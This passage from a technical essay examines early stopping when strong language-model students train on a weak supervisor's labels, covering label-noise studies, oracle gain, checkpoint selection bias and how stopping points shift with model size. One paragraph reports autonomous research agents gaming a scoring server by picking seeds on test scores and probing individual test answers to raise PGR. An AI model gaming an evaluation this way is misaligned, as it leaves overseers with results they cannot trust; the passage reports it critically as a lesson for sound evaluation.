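At a 38% error rate, the annotators' errors reduced performance by over 10 points more than random errors with the same topic confusions. The difference must come from which articles the annotators got wrong. The gaps were similar for four other pretrained language models.

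Huang and colleagues also tracked the classifier's predictions on the mislabelled training articles at the 20% level. With random errors, it gave mostly true labels early and switched to the wrong ones later. With the annotators' errors, it often repeated the wrong labels from the start. Its agreement with the true labels began low and fell further, so there was no early period in which it got most of these articles right. The calculation predicts this pattern for label error in a fast direction.

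Early stopping can help more with some patterned errors than with others. *Towards Robustness to Label Noise in Text Classification via Noise Modeling*, a 2021 paper, made label errors depend on the length of a question, or on whether a news article named the agency AP or Reuters. The best accuracy during training was significantly lower than with random errors. Accuracy still dropped from its best value by the end of training, so stopping early could avoid some of that drop.

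Most of these classifiers are small by current standards. Standard BERT has 110 million parameters. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* tested models with up to 7 billion, but it flipped labels at random rather than using annotators' mistakes. A larger student might handle those mistakes differently. The students from the GPT-4 family did often have a good early period when a smaller model supplied the labels.

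### Memorization or a learned pattern

Researchers often call any fitting of wrong labels "memorization", even when the model has learned a rule. Rączkowska, Osowska-Kurczab and colleagues (2024) built *AlleNoise* from about 500,000 product titles on the Polish marketplace Allegro, 15% of them listed in the wrong category. A classifier trained on the true labels reached 74.9% test accuracy, compared with 72.0% when 15% of the labels had random errors and 63.7% with the real errors. They measured "memorization" as the share of mislabelled products that the classifier put in the same wrong category, but they used products outside the training set.

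That score stayed close to zero with random errors and rose to as much as 70% with the real ones. The classifier had never seen these products, so it can't have memorized their labels. It had learned how products get mislabeled, for example that sellers often list safety shoes as ankle boots, and it applied this to new listings. The three test accuracies come from the last checkpoint, so they don't show how much stopping earlier would have helped.

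A fall in accuracy during the first epoch, such as Burns and colleagues observed, also suggests that the student is learning a pattern in the supervisor's errors, because it has not yet seen any example twice. With unlimited data, a student would never have to repeat an example, yet Burns and colleagues note that one that fits its weak labels should still end up imitating the supervisor perfectly, with a PGR of zero.

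The argument rules out repetition but doesn't prove that the student has learned a pattern. Random errors can do some damage in a single pass if the learning rate is high, because each wrong label moves the weights a long way before other examples can correct them. Fine-tuning may also damage useful knowledge from pretraining, whatever the labels are. An epoch can also contain near-repeats. Burns and colleagues turned each multiple-choice question into several yes/no examples, and their reward-modelling data included several answers to the same conversation. Training the same student separately on random errors and on true labels would help separate these explanations.

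### Running a pilot

A developer can make this comparison on a pilot task with known answers before relying on early stopping for a task without them.

1. Choose a pilot task that resembles the real one. Use the same supervisor, student and training settings.
2. Have the supervisor label the training examples and a separate test set. Use the true labels to sort the test questions into those it got right and those it got wrong.
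3. Train the student on the weak labels and save checkpoints often, especially in the first epoch. At each one, measure the retention rate (the share of the supervisor's correct answers that the student also gets right) and the correction rate (the share of the supervisor's mistakes that the student gets right).
4. Take the true labels for the same training examples and flip as many at random as the supervisor got wrong. On a yes/no task, match the number of wrong "yes" and wrong "no" labels. Train a fresh copy of the student on these and score it on the same two groups of test questions.
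5. Train another copy on the true labels and score it in the same way.

All the runs should use plain yes/no labels. If the supervisor's labels are probabilities and the random ones aren't, a difference between runs could come from the label format instead of the pattern of errors. Every run should also be scored on the same groups of questions, because supervisors tend to get hard questions wrong. A student may have a low correction rate just because the questions are hard, and the run with random errors shows how well a student does on those questions when the errors have no pattern to copy.

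With a supervisor that is right 60% of the time, the student's accuracy is

0.6 × retention rate + 0.4 × correction rate.

For the student in the earlier example, the retention rate rose from 95% at step 2,000 to 98.3% at step 6,000, while the correction rate fell from 37.5% to 12.5%. The higher retention rate added 2 points to accuracy and the lower correction rate took away 10, so the earlier checkpoint was better. If the supervisor were right 90% of the time, the same changes would add 3 points and take away 2.5, so the later checkpoint would be slightly better.

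The case for stopping early depends on whether the retention rate gets close to its final level before the correction rate has fallen far. A falling correction rate is not enough on its own. On a yes/no task it usually starts near 50%, because an untrained student is guessing, and it can drop as soon as the student starts to learn from the weak labels.

| Run with the supervisor's errors | Run with random errors | Likely explanation | What to do |
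|---|---|---|---|
| Retention levels off, then correction falls | Correction stays high | The student learns the error pattern more slowly than the task | Stop early |
| Retention rises while correction falls to a low level | Correction stays high | The student learns the pattern about as fast as the task | Improve the labels or change the training method |
| Correction falls late | Correction falls in much the same way | Memorization, or overly large training steps if the fall comes in the first epoch | Stop early, or try a lower learning rate |
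| Correction stays high | Correction stays high | The student ignores most of the errors | Train to the end |

If accuracy also falls in the run with true labels, the label errors are probably not the main problem. To check for memorization directly, a developer can score the mislabelled training examples against both their wrong and their true labels, as Du and colleagues did with additions. The student has memorized the wrong labels if it repeats them in training but corrects similar mistakes on the test set. If it repeats the mistakes on the test set too, it has learned the pattern.

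The pilot needs a fairly large test set, because the correction rate depends only on the questions the supervisor got wrong. A supervisor with 60% accuracy gets 400 of 1,000 test questions wrong, so a correction rate of 37.5% has a standard error of about 2.4 points. A supervisor with 90% accuracy gets only 100 wrong, which doubles the standard error. The highest of many noisy scores is also likely to overstate the checkpoint's true performance, so it is safer to choose the checkpoint on half of the test questions and measure the gain on the other half.

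If people will supply the labels for the real task, they should supply them for the pilot too. The classifier in *NoisyAG-News* repeated its annotators' mistakes from the start, whereas students in the OpenAI experiments often improved before they picked up a smaller model's errors. The students and tasks also differed, so the type of supervisor may not explain the contrast. But a pilot supervised by a small model could show a useful early period that would not exist with human labels.

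## Measuring how much accuracy an early stop would save

A pilot can show whether a student has a useful early period. To measure how much accuracy stopping early could save, researchers train to the end, score every checkpoint on true labels, and subtract the last score from the best one. This difference, the oracle gain, is the most any stopping rule could have gained by choosing among those checkpoints. It can't be negative, since the last checkpoint is one of the candidates, and because scores fluctuate between checkpoints, it will usually be slightly positive even when continuing to train did no harm.

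### Best and last checkpoints in the OpenAI experiments

Burns and colleagues compared the best and last checkpoints on reward modelling and on the language tasks. The table gives the gains in PGR points, where one point is 0.01 of PGR.

| Task | Training | Checkpoint used for the main results | Best checkpoint's gain over the last | Best checkpoint's gain over the main results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
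| Reward modelling | 1 epoch | Last | about 5 | about 5 |
| Language tasks | up to 2 epochs | Most accurate on held-out weak labels | about 15 | about 10 |

Five points is a lot compared with the usual score on reward modelling, where plain fine-tuning recovered about a tenth of the gap. The best checkpoints would have recovered roughly 15%. No choice of stopping point could have closed the other 85% or so, which means reward modelling was hard for these students mainly for some other reason.

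The main results for the language tasks already include a form of early stopping. The team kept the checkpoint that agreed best with the supervisor's labels on held-out examples, which requires no true labels. This seems to have captured about 5 of the 15 points, so the published language scores could have been about 10 points higher. On chess, the students trained for five epochs without early stopping, so the published scores include any loss of accuracy late in training.

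For reward modelling, the comparison is between two medians over all pairs of supervisor and student. The difference between them can be misleading about individual pairs. Suppose three students finish with PGRs of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, and their best checkpoints score 0.4, 0.3 and 0.5. The median rises from 0.3 to 0.4, although two students gained nothing and the other gained 0.3. Something similar probably happened in these experiments. Accuracy often fell during training when the student was much larger than the supervisor, but when the two were closer in size it typically rose until the end, so stopping early would have gained nothing.

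Picking the best checkpoint requires true labels, and a developer who had some could also train on them, so comparing an oracle-stopped student with one that had only weak labels would be unfair. The oracle gain is still useful as a measurement, because if it is close to zero, there is no point in looking for a better stopping rule.

### Converting PGR points into accuracy

An oracle gain in PGR points is hard to interpret without the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling:

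gain in PGR points = 100 × gain in accuracy / (ceiling accuracy − supervisor accuracy)

With the 30-point gap from the earlier example, an oracle gain of five PGR points equals 1.5 accuracy points. With a five-point gap, the same gain equals only 0.25 accuracy points, or one question in 400.

A larger gain in accuracy can be a smaller gain in performance gap recovered (PGR). Shi and colleagues trained two large models to solve GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and tested a method that filters and replaces weak labels. The method raised the accuracy of Llama 3 70B by 6.30 points, from 75.20% to 81.50%, and that of DeepSeek 67B by 10.55 points, from 62.39% to 72.94%. But PGR rose by 113 points for Llama 3 and only 39 for DeepSeek, because the gap between the weak supervisor's accuracy and the strong model's ceiling was about 5.6 points for Llama 3 and 27.3 for DeepSeek.

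PGR stops being useful when the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling model is almost zero. EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models, trained Llama 3 8B on labels from the much smaller Qwen1.5 0.5B, using 25 language datasets. On four of them, the supervisor, the student and the ceiling model all scored above 0.999 out of 1. The gap was therefore less than 0.001, so a change of 0.0005 in the student's score would have moved PGR by more than 50 percentage points. The group left these four datasets out of its other results.

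EleutherAI measured those scores in ROC AUC rather than accuracy. ROC AUC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen "yes" example a higher score than a randomly chosen "no" example, so it depends only on how the model ranks the examples. If all of a student's scores gradually rise together, making it too likely to answer "yes", its accuracy can fall while its AUC stays the same. The same run could then show an oracle gain in accuracy and none in AUC, so PGR computed from AUC should not be compared directly with PGR computed from accuracy.

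The ceiling should also come from a comparable checkpoint. If researchers take the student's best checkpoint but the ceiling model's last one, any late decline in the ceiling model's accuracy makes the gap look smaller and the student look better. They can avoid this by calculating the gap once, with a ceiling checkpoint chosen on separate validation data, and using that gap for every student checkpoint.

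### Luck in the highest score

Oracle early stopping uses the same test answers to choose a checkpoint and to score it. The highest score is probably due in part to which questions happened to be in the test set, so the oracle gain tends to be too high.

Chance alone can make the best checkpoint in a run score higher than the last one. Suppose a run has 20 checkpoints that would each get 72% of new questions right, so stopping early gains nothing. All 20 are tested on the same 1,000 questions, and for any two checkpoints there are 100 questions that one gets right and the other gets wrong. The difference between their scores then has a standard deviation of 10 questions, or one percentage point. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, the highest of the 20 will on average be 1.3 points above the last one.

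The apparent gain increases with the number of checkpoints:

| Checkpoints | Apparent gain in accuracy points | In PGR points, with a 30-point gap | In PGR points, with a 5-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.8 | 2.7 | 16 |
| 20 | 1.3 | 4.4 | 26 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 5.9 | 35 |

All of these gains are due to chance. They are usually smaller in practice, because neighbouring checkpoints tend to agree more closely than the example assumes. A larger test set also shrinks the gains, and with 10,000 questions they would be a little under a third as large.

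Under these assumptions, chance could produce the five PGR points on reward modelling. Taking the median over many pairs of models wouldn't correct this, because chance raises the highest score in every run. But chance can't easily explain the shape of the training curves, since it would make accuracy move up and down irregularly, and the much larger students tended to improve and then decline. The experiments are therefore good evidence that these students lost accuracy late in training, but weaker evidence about how much they lost.

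Statisticians have studied the same problem in other kinds of model selection. Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, argue that a selection score needs low variance at least as much as it needs to be unbiased, because model selection can overfit a noisy score. Accuracy on true labels is an unbiased score for any one checkpoint, but the highest accuracy among many checkpoints is biased upwards. Teaching notes from the University of Edinburgh warn against comparing many models on the test set.

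Repeated training runs add another source of luck. Fleuret's *Proper evaluation protocols* describes 100 runs of identical code whose error rates ranged from 0.82% to 1.3%. The lowest error rate was close to 20% below the median. That is only about 0.2 accuracy points, but with a five-point gap it would be worth 4 PGR points. A researcher who tries several random seeds and reports the best checkpoint of the best run benefits from luck in both the run and the checkpoint.

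The autonomous agents run by Wen and colleagues exploited this kind of luck. They could submit predictions to the scoring server as often as they liked, which in effect turned the test set into a validation set. In an extreme case, an agent trained models with many random seeds, kept the one with the best score and used it to train the next generation. Agents also worked out individual test answers by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether PGR rose. Wen and colleagues concluded that researchers should test such methods on entirely held-out datasets.

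### Choosing on one set and scoring on another

Splitting the test questions in half, as in the pilot, keeps this luck out of the measured gain. In the example, the researchers would use 500 questions to pick the best of the 20 checkpoints and the other 500 to measure its gain. The chosen checkpoint has no advantage on the second set, so the gain is zero on average. Unlike the ordinary oracle gain, this gain can be negative in a particular run, as we should expect if stopping early makes no difference.

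The researchers can then swap the two halves, repeat the procedure and average the results, so that every question contributes to the measurement. If several yes/no questions come from one original question, as in the OpenAI language tasks, they all belong in the same half. Otherwise, a checkpoint could score well by chance on closely related questions in both halves.

EleutherAI trained each strong student for three epochs, chose a checkpoint by its AUC on a validation set with weak labels, and then measured PGR on a separate test set with true labels. Students beat their supervisors on all 21 of the remaining datasets. The choice of checkpoint can't have inflated this result, because it didn't involve the test set. But the result doesn't show whether an earlier or later checkpoint would have been even better.

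Measuring a small gain requires a large test set. Suppose the chosen checkpoint and the last one differ on 10% of questions, and researchers want a true gain of five PGR points to be twice the standard deviation of the measurement. With a 30-point gap, they need about 1,800 test questions. With a five-point gap, they need about 64,000, because five PGR points are then a quarter of an accuracy point. When the gap is small, a gain of a few PGR points on a test set of ordinary size is weak evidence of a real improvement.

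Testing the chosen checkpoint on separate questions corrects for luck in the scores, but it doesn't show whether stopping at the same step would help in another run. A checkpoint may really be better than its neighbours because of the batches the student had just trained on, and the best step could be different in the next run. To check this, researchers can choose a step using some random seeds and apply it to students trained with others. If the gain disappears, the chosen step doesn't reliably carry over to new runs.

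Researchers should also finish the run before they choose a checkpoint. In *Don't stop me now*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) measured how far the test score of a checkpoint chosen on validation data falls below the best test score in the whole run. They trained small networks on 26 tabular datasets and a larger network on two image datasets. They didn't use language tasks or deliberately corrupt the validation labels.

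They compared two procedures. In one, they trained for the full number of epochs and then picked the checkpoint with the best validation score. In the other, they halted after 20 epochs without an improvement. The table shows the results for the most common training loss, with validation accuracy as the selection score:

| Data | Shortfall when choosing after the full run | Shortfall when halting after 20 epochs without improvement |
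|---|---|---|
| Pictures | 1.8% | 3.0% |
| Tabular | 10.4% | 19.8% |

Each figure is the 95th percentile of the shortfall from the best test accuracy, as a percentage of that accuracy, so 95% of runs fell short by no more than this. Some of the shortfall comes from luck in the best test score. The tabular runs lasted up to 20,000 epochs, and the test sets for the smallest datasets had only about 100 examples each, so the highest score is bound to overstate the model's accuracy. But both procedures are compared with the same best score, so this luck can't explain why stopping early did worse. Some runs stopped before they reached their better checkpoints.

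Halting a weak-to-strong student's training before the planned number of epochs would make the oracle gain look smaller than it is. If training halts at the first dip in accuracy and accuracy would have recovered later, the best checkpoint isn't among the candidates. The last checkpoint also looks better than it should if training halts before a long decline.

### Estimating the gain from final scores

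Many experiments with open models report final scores as their main results. A final score alone doesn't show how much accuracy an early stop would have saved, but comparing it with the student's score before fine-tuning can give a lower bound. The student before fine-tuning is the checkpoint at step zero, so the best checkpoint is at least as good. If the student finishes below its starting score, the oracle gain is at least as large as the drop.

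Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision*, provide such a case for a generative task, in which students write out full solutions instead of choosing between two answers. The supervisors were small Qwen2.5 models that had already learned to reason through reinforcement learning. They wrote solutions to competition-style mathematics problems, and larger students from the same family trained on all of these solutions, right or wrong, for a fixed five epochs. The table gives the percentage of problems solved:

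| Student | Supervisor | Test | Before training | After five epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.5B | MATH | 60.2 | 52.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.5B | OlympiadBench | 25.6 | 16.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.5B | AMC | 40.0 | 35.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.5B | MinervaMath | 13.6 | 26.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 1.5B | MATH | 60.2 | 71.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.5B | MATH | 62.2 | 70.2 |

With the smallest supervisor, the 7-billion-parameter student lost 8.2 points on MATH. That is 41 of the test's 500 problems, too many to attribute to chance alone. Stopping at the best checkpoint would have saved at least those 8.2 points, even if that checkpoint was the untrained student. The five-point drop on AMC is only two of 40 problems and could easily be noise.

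The usual score, PGR, doesn't show this loss. Yuan and colleagues calculate a version of PGR whose ceiling is the same student trained with reinforcement learning. The supervisor solved 32.2% of the MATH problems and the ceiling model solved 80.2%, so the student's final accuracy of 52.0% gives a PGR of about 0.41. The student would have scored 0.58 without training, but 0.41 on its own looks like a moderate success. Researchers who want to know whether weak labels helped therefore have to report the student's score before training as well.

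Performance on MinervaMath nearly doubled in the same run. The untrained student did poorly on this test, and even faulty solutions may have taught it how to set out an answer. The best checkpoint therefore probably differs between tests. A developer who stopped immediately to protect performance on MATH would have given up at least 13 points on MinervaMath. Each oracle gain applies only to the run and test on which it was measured.

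With the 1.5-billion-parameter supervisor, both students in the table ended well above their starting scores on MATH, so training them was better than not training them. An intermediate checkpoint might still have scored higher than the last one, so the final scores don't show how much accuracy an early stop would have gained.

*Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (Yang, Ma and Liu, 2024) gives an earlier, less direct comparison. It used Gemma-2b to supervise Llama2-70b on GSM8K. The supervisor solved 25.2% of the problems, and the student solved 29.0% after fine-tuning on all of the supervisor's solutions. The student solved 56.5% when it instead saw four of those solutions in its prompt, with its weights unchanged, so fine-tuning left it far below what it could do.

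However, the difference of 27.5 points is not an oracle gain, because there may have been no checkpoint in the run that scored close to 56.5%. The untrained student did much worse than that without examples in its prompt. It needed to learn what kind of answer to give, which four examples in a prompt can show. An early checkpoint might have learned this before picking up many of the supervisor's mistakes, but only a training curve could confirm it.

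In some experiments, the student's and supervisor's scores are too close for us to learn anything about stopping. On MATH, Yang and colleagues found that the student supervised by Gemma-2b scored 10.0% against the supervisor's 11.6%. This makes the PGR negative, but the difference is only 8 problems out of 500. In a later test on OlympicArena, a set of very difficult problems, Llama3-70b scored 12.5% after training on solutions from the smaller Llama3-8b-instruct, which scored 11.8%. That is 39 correct answers against 37, out of 313. If two checkpoints of such a student differed on 10% of the questions, their scores would typically differ by five or six answers by chance alone, which is more than the student's two-answer lead over its supervisor.

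A late decline in accuracy doesn't always come from the supervisor's mistakes. In preliminary tests on GSM8K and MATH, Yang and colleagues found that Llama3-70b already showed most of its ability when given examples in its prompt. Fine-tuning improved it only slightly or made it worse, which they attributed to unstable training. An early stop could save accuracy in such a run, but so could a lower learning rate. If accuracy also falls in a control run on true labels, the oracle gain on weak labels overstates how much the student lost by copying its supervisor.

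## Adjusting the stopping point for larger students

To find a good stopping point, a developer has to train a student to the end and test many checkpoints, which is expensive for a large model. It would be cheaper to find the stopping point with a small student and reuse it for a large one. But a larger student can differ in four ways:

- when its true accuracy peaks
- how high the peak is
- how long the useful window lasts, which is the stretch of training where accuracy stays above a level the developer has chosen
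- how far accuracy falls between the peak and the end of training

The reward-modelling curves from Burns and colleagues show when the student's accuracy peaked, how high it got and how far it then fell. The peak came earlier when the student was much larger than the supervisor. The team didn't define a useful level of accuracy, so they didn't measure how long accuracy stayed useful.

The training curves are grouped by the gap between student and supervisor, which grows when the student gets larger or the supervisor gets smaller. A smaller supervisor makes more mistakes for the student to copy, so the earlier peak may come partly from worse labels. To isolate the effect of student size, researchers would have to compare the curves of students of different sizes trained on the same weak labels.

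### If a larger student learns the label error faster

In the original two-direction example, the whole task was in a direction with rate 1 and all of the label error was in a direction with rate 0.05. Suppose the student is useful while its total error is below 0.05, and that a larger student learns the label error faster but the task at the same speed:

| Rate of the label error | Window opens | Lowest error | Window closes | Rise in error after the minimum |
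|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | t = 1.5 | 0.007 at t = 3.2 | t = 11.9 | 0.243 |
| 0.2 | t = 1.8 | 0.044 at t = 2.2 | t = 2.8 | 0.206 |
| 0.5 | never | 0.115 at t = 1.7 | – | 0.135 |

Raising the rate from 0.05 to 0.2 shrinks the window to about a tenth of its length but only moves the best stopping time from 3.2 to 2.2. Above a rate of about 0.22, there is no window. After its minimum, the error rises most in the first row, where the window is longest, because that student had the most accuracy to lose. So a large drop in accuracy by the end of training doesn't show that the window was short.

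A larger student may also learn the task faster. If it learns both the task and the supervisor's errors twice as fast, everything happens in half the time and the lowest error stays the same. If only the task rate doubles, the window opens at t = 0.75 and still closes at t = 11.9, and the error falls to 0.003 at t = 1.9. An earlier peak can therefore be a good or bad sign, depending on whether size speeds up learning the task more than learning the supervisor's errors.

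### Larger models memorize faster

The best-known evidence on how model size affects memorization speed comes from Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues (2022), in *Memorization Without Overfitting*. They trained language models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and counted how many passes through the training text each needed before it could predict 90% of the next words in that text. Larger models needed fewer passes, even at the same learning rate.

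Larger models generally memorized faster, but this didn't mean they overfit earlier. They had memorized more of the training text by the time their perplexity on validation text first rose. (Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text.) When the task was to fill in hidden words instead of predicting the next one, however, larger models were slower to reach 60% memorization and faster only at higher levels.

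Tirumala and colleagues counted every correct prediction on the training text as memorized, even words that a good model could have guessed without seeing the text. Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, removed this ambiguity by training models on 100,000 random sequences of zeros and ones. Larger models still memorized a given sequence earlier. When the team replaced all the sequences with new ones, the models memorized the new set faster than they had the first, and the largest one-layer model memorized some of the new sequences after seeing them once. So we can't completely rule out memorization as the cause of a fall in accuracy during the first epoch, although a learned pattern is more likely.

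The trend mostly continues in larger models. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) reports that, among models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, larger ones needed fewer exposures to memorize a text. In *Democratizing AI* (2025), models with 1 to 13 billion parameters memorized less than 1% of 200 documents after six passes, while two 70-billion-parameter models memorized 47% and 67%. A 405-billion-parameter model memorized more slowly than the 70-billion-parameter models, probably because all the models used the same training settings.

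How much a model's size affects memorization also depends on the fine-tuning method. According to *Impact of Fine-Tuning Methods on Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025), larger models memorized much more under full fine-tuning and under LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. Size made little difference under methods that train only a prompt and leave the model's own weights unchanged.

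These studies measure how fast a model memorizes, but the useful window also depends on how fast it learns the task. *Latent Taxonomies* (2026) compares both speeds in Pythia, a family of open models. Larger models memorized faster, but they were slower to generalize correctly to related categories over the first 1,000 steps of further training. If weak-to-strong students behaved the same way, the window would be shorter for larger students.

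But a weak-to-strong student usually doesn't have to learn its task from scratch. Burns and colleagues found that, on many language tasks, their largest models did about as well with five correctly answered examples in the prompt as they did after fine-tuning. Such a student probably needs very little training to learn what the task is, so its stopping window may begin almost immediately.

The kind of label error may matter more than the student's size. In *NoiseBench*, a small language model and a much larger one both memorized real errors sooner than simulated ones.

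The window for stopping can also depend on whether developers measure loss or accuracy. Ruan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters on worked solutions to mathematics problems. The larger models' test perplexity was lower early in training but later rose faster. Accuracy held up much better. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 75.6% on GSM8K after three epochs and 76.4% after ten, although its perplexity had risen several-fold. Its average on less similar tests fell from 60.2% to 58.1%. A developer who stopped when perplexity began to rise would have gained nothing on GSM8K and perhaps a little on the other tests.

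### Larger students repeat fewer of the supervisor's mistakes

Burns and colleagues found that larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' errors than smaller ones did, although we might expect the opposite if larger models memorize faster. On test questions, larger students agreed with the supervisor less often, and on the language tasks the difference was greatest where the supervisor was wrong.

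Early stopping doesn't explain why larger students agree less with their supervisor, because the same thing happened on chess and reward modelling, where the team didn't use early stopping. The team suggests that pretrained models may have trouble fitting the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least when fine-tuning data is limited.

The two findings are compatible, partly because they concern different examples. Tirumala and colleagues tested models on their training text after many passes, while the agreement figures come from new questions after one to five epochs. A student could memorize thousands of wrong training labels without repeating that kind of mistake on new questions.

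On a yes/no task, agreeing with a supervisor's mistake means getting the question wrong. A larger student knows more of the answers, so it will agree with fewer mistakes even if it is just as likely to copy the supervisor when it doesn't know. In chess, a student can disagree with the supervisor's mistake and still be wrong, because there are many possible wrong moves. For a given supervisor, larger students recovered less of the performance gap on chess even though they agreed with the supervisor less, so lower agreement doesn't always mean better answers.

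A larger student could also learn errors faster but end up learning fewer of them. In the two-direction example, the rate r determines the speed and the label error e determines the final amount. Suppose that in the error direction the small student has r = 0.05 and e = 0.5, and the large one has r = 0.2 and e = 0.25. At t = 3.2, the large student has learned more label error, 0.12 against 0.07. The small student overtakes it at about t = 12 and ends with twice as much. The large student's useful window runs from about t = 1.5 to 11.2, nearly as long as the small student's, although it learns the label error four times as fast.

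The linear students that Li and Cai studied inherit only errors they can represent, so the label error e might be smaller for a larger student if its internal features match the supervisor's mistakes less closely. But a larger student may also be able to represent more kinds of error.

A larger student can lose more accuracy during training than a smaller one and still copy fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. Suppose a supervisor gets 60 of 100 questions right, and both students keep 57 of those correct answers throughout. The small student corrects 4 of the 40 mistakes and stays at 61%. The large student corrects 15 at its peak but only 10 at the end, so its accuracy falls from 72% to 67%. It still repeats only 30 mistakes, while the small student repeats 36. Low agreement with the supervisor at the end of training is therefore not a reason to skip early stopping.

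### Learning rate and schedule

Training settings can move the window as much as the student's size can. In the linear model, the training time t is the sum of learning rates over all steps. With a constant learning rate of 0.01, the window from t = 1.5 to 11.9 covers steps 150 to 1,190. If the developer doubles the rate, the window covers steps 75 to 590.

Ruan and colleagues found something similar in a language model. Lowering the learning rate delayed the rise in test perplexity, but perplexity still rose sharply when they trained for 20 epochs. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) proves that a good stopping time exists for a simple kind of network and gives an upper bound on that time. The bound is inversely proportional to the learning rate, as in the linear model, but it also grows with the student's width. Because it is only an upper bound, wider students don't necessarily peak later,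 but it doesn't support a rule that they always peak earlier.

The schedule for lowering the learning rate during a run also matters. A common choice is the cosine schedule, in which the rate falls slowly at first, then faster, then slowly again until it reaches zero. Halfway through its steps, such a run has covered 82% of its total t. Suppose the best checkpoint in a 1,000-step run is at step 500. If the developer plans a new run with only 500 steps, the rate falls twice as fast, and the student reaches only 61% of the old checkpoint's t. It is safer to keep the 1,000-step schedule and stop at step 500.

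An early peak in a large student may also come from too high a learning rate, because larger models seem to become unstable more easily. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* reports LoRA runs on data checked for consistency. All the runs whose validation loss ended well above its minimum used the highest learning rate, 0.003, and most were of larger models. An 8-billion-parameter model trained at a constant rate of 0.003 finished far above its best loss, but a cosine schedule largely prevented this.

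It is less clear whether larger students generally need lower learning rates. In the same experiments, the best LoRA rate was about 0.001 for every model from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Ruan and colleagues also used LoRA but found that larger models did better with lower rates. Their runs lasted up to ten epochs instead of one, and a rate that works for a short run may be too high for a long one.

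### Batch size and the number of weak labels

In the linear model, the window covers the same steps at any batch size, but smaller batches give more steps per epoch. Suppose there are 20,000 weak labels and the learning rate is a constant 0.01. One epoch with batches of 32 takes 625 steps and ends at t = 6.25, inside the window. With batches of 8, it takes 2,500 steps and ends at t = 25, long after the window ends.

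"Partway through the first epoch" can therefore mean very different amounts of training. Burns and colleagues used batches of 220 examples for reward modelling and 32 for the language tasks, so the reward models took about a seventh as many steps to train on the same number.

Developers may also lower the learning rate when they use smaller batches, which partly offsets the extra steps. In *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026), the best rate fell by more than half when the batch size went from 64 to 8. The shift was the same for a narrow and a wide model. But in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, the best LoRA rate hardly depended on batch size, so a developer can't assume that a lower rate will cancel out the extra steps.

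More weak labels can lengthen the window or make it easier to miss. If the errors are random, four times as many labels halve e, and the window closes at about t = 45 instead of 11.9. If the errors are systematic, e stays at 0.5 and the window still closes at 11.9, but each epoch has four times as many steps. In the example with batches of 32, one epoch leaves a total error of about 0.02 with 20,000 labels and about 0.13 with 80,000.

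*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* proves that a linear student trained to convergence beats its teacher only when the number of weak labels is in a middle range. With too few labels, the student can't learn the task, and with too many, it inherits the teacher's errors.

A student can memorize a very small training set early in training, because even a short run repeats each example many times. In *Skewed Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025), memorization rose steeply within the first 100 steps when there were only 256 training examples.

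If the size of the training set changes, the developer must choose whether to keep the number of steps or the number of epochs the same. Keeping the number of epochs the same probably makes more sense if the student is memorizing individual labels, because memorization depends on how often it trains on each one. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, where the labels were consistent, adding examples didn't move the best stopping point beyond about two epochs. If the student is learning a pattern in the errors, keeping the number of steps the same is probably better, because every new example can reinforce the pattern.

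### Moving from a small student to a large one

A stopping point chosen by testing a small student can be wrong for a large one, even with identical settings. The small student is closer in size to the supervisor, so its accuracy is more likely to rise until the end of training. A developer who tested only the small student might conclude that early stopping was unnecessary and train the large student past its peak accuracy.

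More pretraining can change the result too, even if the student stays the same size. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested hundreds of checkpoints from the pretraining of two model families. Students began to beat their supervisors only after enough pretraining. Their theory also suggests a limit on how good the student can become. Call the student's distance from the correct solution d. Training on weak labels is certain to pull the student closer only while

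μd > φ,

where μ is the strength of the pull that true labels would exert and φ is the most that the supervisor's errors can distort it. The guarantee ends at d = φ/μ. If a small and a large student differ in pretraining as well as size, a developer can't tell which of the two moved the peak.

The safest option is to run the pilot with the large student itself. If that is too expensive, the developer can train several smaller students on the same weak labels and see whether the best stopping point moves steadily with size. Suppose it comes at step 4,000 for a student with 1 billion parameters, 2,800 for one with 3 billion and 2,000 for one with 9 billion. Each tripling in size multiplies the step by about 0.7, so a reasonable guess for a 27-billion-parameter student is step 1,400. Because this guess rests on only three points and noisy scores, the developer should still save checkpoints well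 to either side of it, for example from step 700 to 2,800. The slow 405-billion-parameter model in *Democratizing AI* shows that such a trend can reverse.

### How to space the checkpoints

If a larger student learns everything twice as fast, its window opens and closes at half the original step numbers. The ratio between the two steps stays the same, so checkpoints should be spaced by a constant factor instead of a constant number of steps. The window from t = 1.5 to 11.9 has a ratio of almost 8, so if checkpoints are saved at steps 100, 200, 400, 800 and so on, at least one is certain to fall inside the window. Doubling could miss the window from t = 1.8 to 2.8, which has a ratio of only about 1.56, so being sure of a checkpoint there requires a smaller factor, such as 1.5.

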